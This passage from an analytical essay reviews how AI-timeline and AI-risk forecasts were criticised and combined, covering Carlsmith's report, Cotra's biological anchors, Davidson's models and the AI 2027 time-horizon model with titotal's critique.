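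A third problem is that an argument can fail while its conclusion is still true. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well-reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought this number much too low. He and another reviewer, a forecaster, were concerned that Carlsmith had listed the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe, when one could equally list the things that must go right for a good future. If a good future needs five steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of a good future is only 33%. Being cautious about each step therefore makes either catastrophe or safety look unlikely, depending on which list is used.

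Premise-by-premise review is still useful. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable, and multiplying the probabilities of the premises helps correct this. To check for the opposite error, making the outcome look too improbable, a reviewer can separately estimate the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't, then reexamine the premises if the two don't add up to 100%. Reviewers of timeline arguments also need to check whether a failed premise would only delay the result. If a chip shortage stops AGI from arriving by 2035, it might still arrive in 2038.

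Carlsmith's table probably omits some reviewers' views, since he could publish only the reviews whose authors agreed to publication, and one academic economist declined. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to over 10% about a year after finishing the draft, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

### Combining several reports into one forecast

Someone then has to decide what a set of reviewed reports implies together. Karnofsky did this in a single table. Its three sources with probabilities were a survey of AI researchers, the biological anchors report and the semi-informative priors report:

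| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

Karnofsky did not say how he got from the first three rows to the last. A simple average for 2100 would be 57%. If the first two sources count equally, the third needs a weight of about 15% to bring the average to two-thirds. The same calculation for 2060 gives it almost no weight. He probably wasn't averaging. He treated the first two sources as direct estimates, but listed the semi-informative priors report under "angles on the burden of proof", as a reason not to find early AI surprising. That is a defensible way to use the report, but a reader who trusts it more than he does can't work out how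 much to change his forecast.

A small group made this complaint in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), for a challenge run by the organisation Training for Good. Red-teaming means looking for weaknesses in a plan or argument. The group recommended that Karnofsky state how much weight he gave each source, define transformative AI more concretely, and check whether language barriers had hidden relevant Chinese research. They also noted that six of the nine pieces in the table came from Open Philanthropy itself.

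The group nevertheless judged his forecast reasonable. They fitted curves to the three sources and combined them in several ways, which gave 27–41% by 2060 and 74–80% by 2100. Karnofsky's figures are above the 2060 range and below the 2100 range. Part of the 2060 gap arises because they fitted the curves only to the values for 2036 and 2100, which lowered the survey's 49% for 2060 to about 41%. The group described the exercise as a rough check, and it is no more than that. In response to one of the group's requests, Karnofsky added a note to the article saying that the report on past AI forecasts had not been reviewed.

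Epoch AI's 2023 literature review came closer to what the red team wanted. Epoch's staff rated how much they trusted each published timeline model and used the ratings as weights. These were still the judgments of a few colleagues, but a reader who disagreed could change a weight and recalculate. Weights can't remove overlap between models, though. For instance, the biological anchors report draws on the report about brain computation, so an error in the latter could affect both.

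Both summaries are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate most of the evidence that forecasters use today. Benjamin Todd reviewed expert forecasts for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025, and RAND's review followed in 2026. Sarma and colleagues don't produce a combined date. They trace the disagreement to three cruxes: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, how fast the economy will adopt it, and how quickly AI will improve after reaching human level. For the first, they suggest watching whether training runs costing $10 billion or more improve performance on new kinds of problem. This is less convenient than Karnofsky's last row, but readers can use it to judge which news should change the forecast.

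### Paying for criticism

A prize can attract people the funder would not have known to commission as reviewers, and who may think the whole approach is wrong. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that could change its views on AI timelines or on the risk of catastrophe. An essay could change those views by moving a judge's central estimate, changing the shape of the judge's probability distribution, clarifying a concept or identifying a crux. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries. Six winners shared $225,000, with two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000.

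The winning essay most relevant to timelines was by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. If people expected AI to make them very rich soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest rates, but long-term rates were low. The argument is attractive because investors lose money when they are wrong, but it assumes that they had thought about transformative AI. A reader who had published a rebuttal was puzzled that the judges rated the essay so highly. Most of the other winning entries were about risk.

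The judges warned that they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. They could also imagine another panel choosing different winners. These caveats are fair, but they make the result hard to use. Schukraft doesn't say which arguments the judges found convincing, so outsiders can't tell whether the judges accepted a winning essay's conclusion or only valued the way it was argued. When readers asked how the contest had affected the funder, the organiser replied that the winning entries together had not moved the judges' views "a ton".

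Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the results of the institute's persuasion tournament, which the funder considered the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. The funder had previously recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute, so the award went to a group it already knew.

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had published its own probabilities for AGI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose arguments moved those probabilities past stated thresholds. Success was much easier to define than in Open Philanthropy's contest, since the fund would have had to announce a new number. But FTX collapsed that November, before the fund could award the prizes.

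One weakness of the offer was that the people funding the prize also decided whether they had been persuaded. One potential entrant wrote that experts would be more willing to take part if the fund could show that a critical review had ever changed its staff's minds. He suggested starting with the reviews of Davidson's reports and explaining why those had not done so. A prize for changing a forecast also rewards persuasion whether or not the new forecast is better, and forecasts about 2043 can't be checked until long after the prize is paid.

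### Did criticism change anything?

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thinks outside criticism had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. In his 2025 post, he argues that two bad estimates effectively determined its funding before ChatGPT: a median of 30 years or more until AGI, and a chance of ruin below 10%. He says staff told him MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly the views in Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. He had published a long critique of Cotra's method in 2021, and believes it changed nothing. He also finds it predictable that the 2023 contest rewarded people who argued for later dates or lower risk. The organiser explained that the best challenges to a worried funder will naturally come from less worried people, but this is only true if nobody has a good case for being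 more worried.

Some of the people who replied to him had inside knowledge. One wrote that many staff thought AGI would probably arrive within 30 years and that the risk was above 10%. They also thought grants could achieve more in worlds with short timelines and high risk, so most of the safety funding was aimed at those worlds regardless of a report's median. Another denied that the organisation had held back a report implying faster progress until ChatGPT made such views respectable, saying that the report's model had existed for a year and that feedback and checks had caused the delay. Others pointed out that superforecasters in 2022 expected much less spending on AI training than Cotra had forecast two years earlier. Deferring to outside forecasters on that question would have made Open Philanthropy more wrong.

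Yudkowsky answers that dissent inside an organisation matters only if the dissenters control money or publicity. That is a reasonable standard. Recollections in a comment thread can't show that it was met, though a list of grants with the reasons given at the time might. But his own evidence is mostly what staff said to a disappointed applicant, and an organisation can turn down MIRI while still taking short timelines seriously.

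One commenter's account suggests that publishing an argument in a form others can alter can be useful even to readers who reject its conclusion, an influence that neither side was counting. Before ChatGPT was released, he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, replaced the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can give either date, people are choosing inputs to match their intuitions. The commenter accepted that this happens but said that working with the model had also changed his intuitions.

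Much of this dispute would be easier to settle if Open Philanthropy had recorded each decision-maker's probabilities before and after a review, with the reason for any change. The published record has only scattered cases. Carlsmith doubled his estimate after a set of reviews and a year of AI progress, and either could have been the cause.

Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to check influential models, rather than the people who produce or commission them. They recommend the hostile scrutiny that climate models and economic forecasts receive. Outsiders would attack the core assumptions, vary the inputs openly and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. They also want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and universities, governments and civil society each to be able to check the models, so that the checking doesn't depend on one funder's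 interest.

Independence may be hard in such a small field. In its acknowledgements, RAND thanks Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the prominent sceptic Arvind Narayanan for feedback. A validator could hardly avoid consulting people like these, because few others know the models well enough. It could at least choose the reviewers itself, pay for more than seven hours of their time, and make publication a condition of the job, so that nobody could withdraw an inconvenient review.

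## Models that derive a date from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report turned each premise into a number, so readers could put in their own. To use a model like Cotra's, someone who thinks that human-level AI will need "far more computing power than we have" has to specify how much more and how fast the shortfall will shrink. Anyone who disagrees with the resulting date has to say which number or which part of the formula is wrong.

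Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. She first asked how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and then when a company or government could pay for it. In a 2022 guide to the report, Epoch AI defends the focus on computation partly because computation is easy to measure. Another reason for this focus is that many of the neural network designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them.

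### How much computation the training needs

Computation comes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For a neural network, Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and set *F* ten times higher, at 10¹⁶, because 2020 designs were probably less efficient than a brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. She estimated *P* at 3 × 10¹⁴ from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. The last term, *KP*^α, is the number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, a network with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times the examples.

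*H*, the effective horizon length, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, that is about a second. Cotra thought the horizon for automating customer service calls would be much shorter than the minutes a call lasts, because most of the work is learning to write sensible English. If the model must acquire an ability such as learning new skills quickly, which evolution selected for over whole lifetimes, each training example might last months or years.

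Suppose each example lasts about eight hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds, and the model needs one example per parameter. Training then takes 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³⁵ FLOP. This is close to Cotra's median for medium-length horizons, and about a trillion times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar's training run was the most expensive of 2019.

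She didn't trust one such calculation, so she used six "anchors", each a different hypothesis about what the brain implies for training. The weights are her probabilities that each hypothesis best describes the minimum requirement:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, examples of one second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
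| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), with examples lasting years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

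(Summaries often get this table wrong. Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights for short and long horizons, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, counts five anchors.)

The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed by animal nervous systems since neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor's brain performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, roughly as much as a nematode worm's, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

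The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in a billion seconds. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed far more practice than people do; AlphaStar had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Even then, the anchor gave a substantial chance that a transformative model would cost no more to train than AlphaStar, or about $1 million. Cotra thought some company would already have built one at that price, so she ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and made amounts up to 10²⁷ less likely. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. A reader who doubts that companies spot opportunities so quickly can undo this step and see how the result changes.

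### When somebody can afford it

Three trends close the gap between the computation that training needs and the amount anyone can afford. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, which Cotra expected to halve roughly every two to three years, with a limit on the total reduction that depends on the anchor. Computation also gets cheaper, its price halving every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

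If *C*(*t*) is the computation affordable in year *t*, *R*ᵢ(*t*) the amount needed under anchor *i*, and *w*ᵢ the anchor's weight, then the probability that a transformative model is affordable is

*P*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × Pr(*R*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *C*(*t*))

The following simplified calculation uses only the median of the medium-horizon anchor. It starts in 2025 with Cotra's figures of $1 billion for the largest run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. It assumes that the requirement halves every two years until it has fallen by a factor of 1,000, the largest reduction she allows for this anchor, and that American GDP grows by 3% a year.

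| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The lines cross in about 2044. The requirement is a median, so the anchor gives a 50% chance that the amount affordable in that year is enough. Suppose that in 2045 the chances are 90% for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 50% for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10% for the long-horizon anchor and zero for evolution. Multiplying each chance by its anchor's weight and adding the results gives 44%. These chances are invented, but the total is close to Cotra's own result of about 47% by 2050. "None of these" adds nothing to the total, because she assumed that if even the evolution anchor is too low, nobody will build transformative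 AI this century.

Cotra's full calculation gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) adds that the probability by 2036 was about 15%, and that these figures roughly matched her all-things-considered view at the time.

### Which inputs move the date

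Once the premises are numbers, anyone can change one and watch the date. Here is the same simplified calculation with one input altered at a time:

| Change | Median of the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Ten times more computation needed | 2051 |
| Ten times less computation needed | 2041 |
| Requirement halves every year, same ceiling | about eight months earlier |
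| Requirement halves every year, no ceiling | 2039 |
| No algorithmic progress | 2066 |
| Price of computation halves every five years | 2059 |
| Price of computation stops falling in 2025 | after 2100 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the date less than a twofold error in how fast prices fall. The table also shows the importance of the ceiling on algorithmic progress, which a reader of the prose could easily miss. Doubling the speed of that progress makes almost no difference while the ceiling stays in place, because progress just stops sooner. Disputing Cotra's halving time while accepting her ceiling therefore does little to change the forecast.

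Astral Codex Ten's retrospective recounts a related criticism by the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that the report is an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, will continue. If it does, there will eventually be enough computation for almost any anchor, and if it doesn't, the anchors hardly matter. The last row of the table supports this. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that working out what follows from them is still useful. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because hardly anyone expected a meteor before 2050, while many people who work on chips expected prices to fall more slowly.

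The 2022 persuasion tournament provides another check on Cotra's figures. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* matches several of the tournament's questions to her figures for prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared the two sets and found that the halving time for prices explained much of the difference in the resulting dates. It found Cotra a bit too optimistic about how much the largest training run would cost by 2025, and the tournament's forecasters much too conservative. It also gave their long-run price forecasts little weight because their figures for 2024 and 2030 already looked wrong.

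Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet, and such a task may depend on several skills that improve separately. Both reasons are sensible, but they don't establish how much slower progress would be. She invited readers to change her figure, which later turned out to be her most consequential mistake.

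Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for using a probability distribution for the training requirement but single values for the price halving time and the rate of algorithmic progress. He concluded that the model was overconfident. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to prices halving every 2.5 years, halving every five years and not falling at all. In the simplified calculation, these give 2044, 2059 and some time after 2100. Entering only the middle value gives 2059 and omits the other two possibilities. Cotra did publish an aggressive and a conservative version of her forecast, with medians of about 2040 and 2090. Readers could see from these how far the date might move, but not how likely either version was, so they couldn't combine them into one distribution.

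### Where the weights come from

The weights on the anchors are harder to check than prices. Cotra admits that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less computing power would be enough, but could see how someone might say one-third. Using one-third, while keeping the relative weights of those anchors the same, lowers the 44% in the example above to 18% without changing any measurements.

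In an external review published in November 2022, Jennifer Lin objected that prior beliefs like these dominate the result. That seems right about the probability that the whole approach works, but less so about the choice between anchors. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the hypothesis of a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. In Cotra's defence, a prior with a number and a written argument is easier to criticise than one that a forecaster never states. For instance, she set "none of these" at only 10% because AI systems could already do some things that animals evolved to do, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution had used. She thought 25% was defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

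David Roodman's main criticism of the draft, in an April 2020 review titled *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach to weighting the hypotheses. Suppose one anchor centres on 10³¹ FLOP, another on 10³⁸, and both are equally uncertain. Cotra's method treats them as rivals and keeps both peaks, each with half of the probability. If they were instead two independent, noisy measurements of one quantity, the right combination would be a single narrower peak at about 10³⁴·⁵, which is not the most likely value under either anchor. Keeping both peaks is the better choice here, because a model that needs examples lasting years and one that needs examples lasting seconds are different accounts of how training works, but someone who thinks most of the accounts are wrong has little reason to average them.

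### Whether the brain is relevant at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the amount of computation brains or evolution used has no useful connection to the amount an AI developer will need, because the developer will use different methods. He expected new ideas to make calculations based on biology obsolete, just as money could not have bought an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920.

*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten, includes one of Yudkowsky's examples, about AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. If algorithmic progress only halves the computation needed every two or three years, ten years of progress should reduce it by a factor of 10 to 32 (Yudkowsky used eight to 16). Someone with the knowledge of 2006 and 32 times AlphaGo's computing power should then have been able to match the program. But in 2006, researchers were only beginning to publish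 ways of training deep networks. The most important ideas seem to make a task possible, rather than reduce the computation it needs by a few times.

Cotra had seen this difficulty. She distinguished steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which turns a task from practically impossible into feasible. Her model allows for breakthroughs, but she assumed that they wouldn't make transformative AI possible this century in the "none of these" case, so they had no effect on her dates. She also said that the model probably overstated the chance of late dates, since over several decades researchers would find routes to transformative AI other than scaling up 2020 methods. She thought it probably overstated the chance of very early dates too, because obstacles such as regulation could cause delays.

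This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AI sooner. He thought that if existing methods wouldn't produce it until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. He and Cotra disagreed about how much of that improvement a trend in efficiency can capture. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had replaced deep learning by 2026, so events had so far supported Cotra's reliance on measurable progress more than her predicted date.

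Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have pointed out but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date. The late limit is easier to defend. If developers could use as much computation as evolution did, it would be surprising if they still couldn't produce something as capable as a human, and any new idea would only make it easier. Yudkowsky's objection therefore does little to weaken this limit. It weakens the early limit much more, because nothing about the brain rules out a better method that needs less computation than any anchor predicts.

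Even the late limit applies to the amount of computation, so it limits the date only if the price of computation keeps falling. Karnofsky also seems to have used the model for more than its early and late limits, since his own forecast of about 50% by 2060 is close to the model's median.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave the most enthusiastic defence of Cotra's framework. In the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compared it to climate models and argued that everyone should derive their timelines from some version of it. He thought the framework made hardly any assumptions. For example, someone who believes a shortage of data is the real obstacle can raise the training requirement, then lower it as data collection improves.

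This flexibility makes the model useful for stating a view but poor for testing it. If a number labelled "computation needed" describes a shortage of data, nobody can check it against measurements of computation. Hobbhahn's version has the same problem. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he tells readers to ignore his anchor weights because he had adjusted them to allow for wars, pandemics and other things that Cotra's model leaves out. His overall forecast, with 2025–2040 as the most likely period, is still meaningful, but the weights can no longer be read as claims about brains.

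A model can show that a person's views contradict each other. For example, someone who accepts the medium-horizon anchor and all three trends can't also hold that transformative AI is very unlikely by 2060, unless they name an obstacle outside the model. But the model still produces a date when the anchor is irrelevant, and varying the inputs can't show that a necessary input is missing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

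Cotra's model left out the effect of AI on AI research. Tom Davidson added it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. Cotra's model sets the pace of its trends in algorithms and prices in advance. In Davidson's model, AI speeds up those trends by taking over part of the research behind them. This leads to better AI, which takes over more of the research.

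Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that AI goes from automating 20% of research tasks to 100% in four equal steps, each of which would take human researchers two years on their own. Automated tasks take no time, and people work on the rest. The steps begin with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of tasks automated, so they take 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 years. The whole transition takes four years instead of eight. This speed-up depends on human labour being what limits research. If each step also needs a year of experiments that AI can't shorten, the transition takes at least four years however good the AI becomes.

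According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (The one-year difference from Cotra's 2052 presumably comes from reading the same curve slightly differently.) That is a large effect for one premise, and it depends on estimates for which there was very little data in 2023, such as how much research slows down when one task in ten still needs a person. Davidson's model also has many more inputs than Cotra's, so it can represent more objections, but readers have more numbers to check.

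Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, calculates investment instead of assuming a trend. It combines a model of AI development with one of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on chips and research based on what automation will earn them. If automating the next group of tasks looks profitable, investment grows, which brings more automation and more income to invest. This avoids a weakness of Cotra's model, in which spending doubles every two years regardless of how well AI is doing. But it adds a strong assumption that investors understand how profitable automation will be, whereas real investors may doubt that it will happen at all.

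### A forecast that ignores the technology

Davidson's earlier report on semi-informative priors (2021), by contrast, uses no facts about brains, chips or neural networks. It treats the attempt to build AGI as a series of trials that have all failed so far and estimates how likely the next ones are to succeed. The basic idea goes back to Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet.

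Suppose research began in 1956 and each year counts as one trial. Before any of them, the chance that the first would succeed was 1 in 300. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is

1 / (300 + *n*)

If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, it falls to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure, by 2020. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is then about 4%, or 9% if the first year's chance was 1 in 100. Calendar years may be the wrong unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If we count research effort instead, and the next 16 years contain as much of it as the previous 64, the chance is 15% with the original 1 in 300.

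Davidson based his starting probabilities on how often ambitious technological goals have succeeded, and considered both researchers' time and computation as measures of effort. His central estimate of about 8% by 2036 was roughly half of Cotra's 15%. The method doesn't account for breakthroughs, since a year in which AI learns to write working software counts as a failure, just as 1975 does. For the same reason, a persuasive story about the technology can't change the estimate.

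Davidson's starting chance is as much a matter of judgment as Cotra's weights, but his model has only a few such choices, so readers can see fairly quickly where its answer comes from. Comparing the two models can also reveal errors that changing the inputs of one model can't, because they have different structures and a mistake about brains would affect only one of them. Their agreement on a chance of somewhere around 10% by 2036 is therefore slightly better evidence than agreement between two versions of Cotra's spreadsheet would be. The advantage is slight because Cotra and Davidson both worked for Open Philanthropy and knew each other's views, and because their results for 2100 were far apart, at 78% and 20%. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 the central estimates of models based on computing power had moved to the 2030s. Davidson's rule would have counted the years in between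 only as more failures, apart from the growth in research effort.

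## Models that extrapolate the length of tasks AI can do

Cotra had to use brains and evolution to estimate the computing power needed for human-level work, because AI systems in 2020 could do too little of that work to measure. By 2025, AI systems could do much more of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence of how far away AGI is than comparisons with the brain, and that METR's time horizon is the best benchmark to extrapolate.

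METR tests each model on tasks, mostly in software, that took skilled people different lengths of time, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with that time. The model's horizon is usually the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Horizons set at 80% are about five times shorter. The trend is a line fitted to the models' horizons by release date.

### From a trend to a superhuman coder

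The scenario *AI 2027* has AI overtaking human programmers in early 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave the quantitative case for that date by forecasting when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. People might still have to decide which experiments to run.

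The simpler of their two methods, time-horizon extension, started from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months measured for 2019–2025 and the 3.5 months measured since 2024. They added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they release. They also moved the dates earlier because AI would help with research. Most inputs were ranges, and a program repeatedly drew values from them to produce a distribution of dates.

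Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was about 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects could probably do the job, but he required a much longer horizon on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, and the people who set the times were not the best experts and didn't know the code they were working on. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

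### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant before any help from AI, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The shrinking version drew the most criticism. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

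The total approaches 45 months as *n* grows but never reaches it, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) solved the formula for the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number.

The date of infinity doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. The table shows the wait under each curve, before any of the other adjustments:

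| Horizon at the start | Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | just under 45 months |

On the curve where doubling times shrink, Lifland and Jurkovic's large disagreement about the required horizon changes the arrival date by only eight months. titotal credits a Reddit user with running the actual simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because many runs used other curves.

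Lifland and colleagues (2025) reply in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time. They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. Under their rule, a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would go with a first doubling of about 16 years. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it means that nearly all the model's information about the present has to come from the present doubling time. Their 80% range for that was 2.5 to 9 months. Because the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, that range alone puts the date anywhere from 25 to 90 months away.

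The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters just as much. At 10%, the projected task length becomes infinite in 45 months. At 5% it takes 90 months, and at 15% it takes 30. The April version used exactly 10% in every run where doubling times shrank. Lifland added uncertainty about this figure in May.

### Why past data can't choose the curve

titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both grow faster than an exponential, both have three adjustable numbers, and they fit about equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a few months. A further set of six curves, each with a story about which data points to trust, put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. METR's own plain exponential gave 2031 with Jurkovic's required horizon and 2035 with Lifland's.

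Waiting for more data helps less than one might hope. These are the horizons that the two main curves give from the same start in March 2025, again without any help from AI:

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| September 2026 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | about 5 working years |

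For the first 18 months the curves differ by less than a factor of two, a gap that a slightly different doubling time could also explain. By the time the difference is obvious, the faster curve is close to the horizon required for a superhuman coder. Choosing between the curves before then requires some other reason to expect one of them.

The authors' reasons changed between April and December 2025. In April they cited the recent speed-up in METR's data, a feeling that long tasks resemble each other more than short ones do, and the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. titotal showed that the last point, if valid, is probably evidence against their position, since longer delays in the past would make recent progress look faster than it was. The authors withdrew that argument, and by December they no longer relied much on the recent speed-up either.

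The main remaining argument was one that Lifland and colleagues had chosen not to rely on in April. An AI's horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal objected that an infinite horizon would mean doing tasks that take a person forever. Lifland and colleagues reply that the AI only has to do everything people can do, at a high enough success rate.

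That reply seems right about the eventual shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that growth speeds up between task lengths of 15 minutes and a few months, the range that determines the date. Their argument for a speed-up there is that long projects mostly need planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between projects better than specialised knowledge does. Under the 10% rule, going from one month to two should take about a third less time than going from one day to two, assuming 20 working days in a month. titotal doubts that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

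Lifland tested his intuition by estimating the difficulty of different doublings before checking what his estimates implied for the formula. He expected the speed-up to begin at horizons of weeks to months, and concluded that the 10% rule was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the rule because he found no equally simple formula that matched his estimates better. The exercise was sensible, but the result was poor for a curve used in nearly half of the runs.

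### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which tries to list what METR's tasks leave out. It starts with the date when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks also made by METR, by scoring about as well as the best human could in eight hours. It then adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps between that and a superhuman coder. The medians are in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the last column combines the estimates of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch:

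| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear feedback | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
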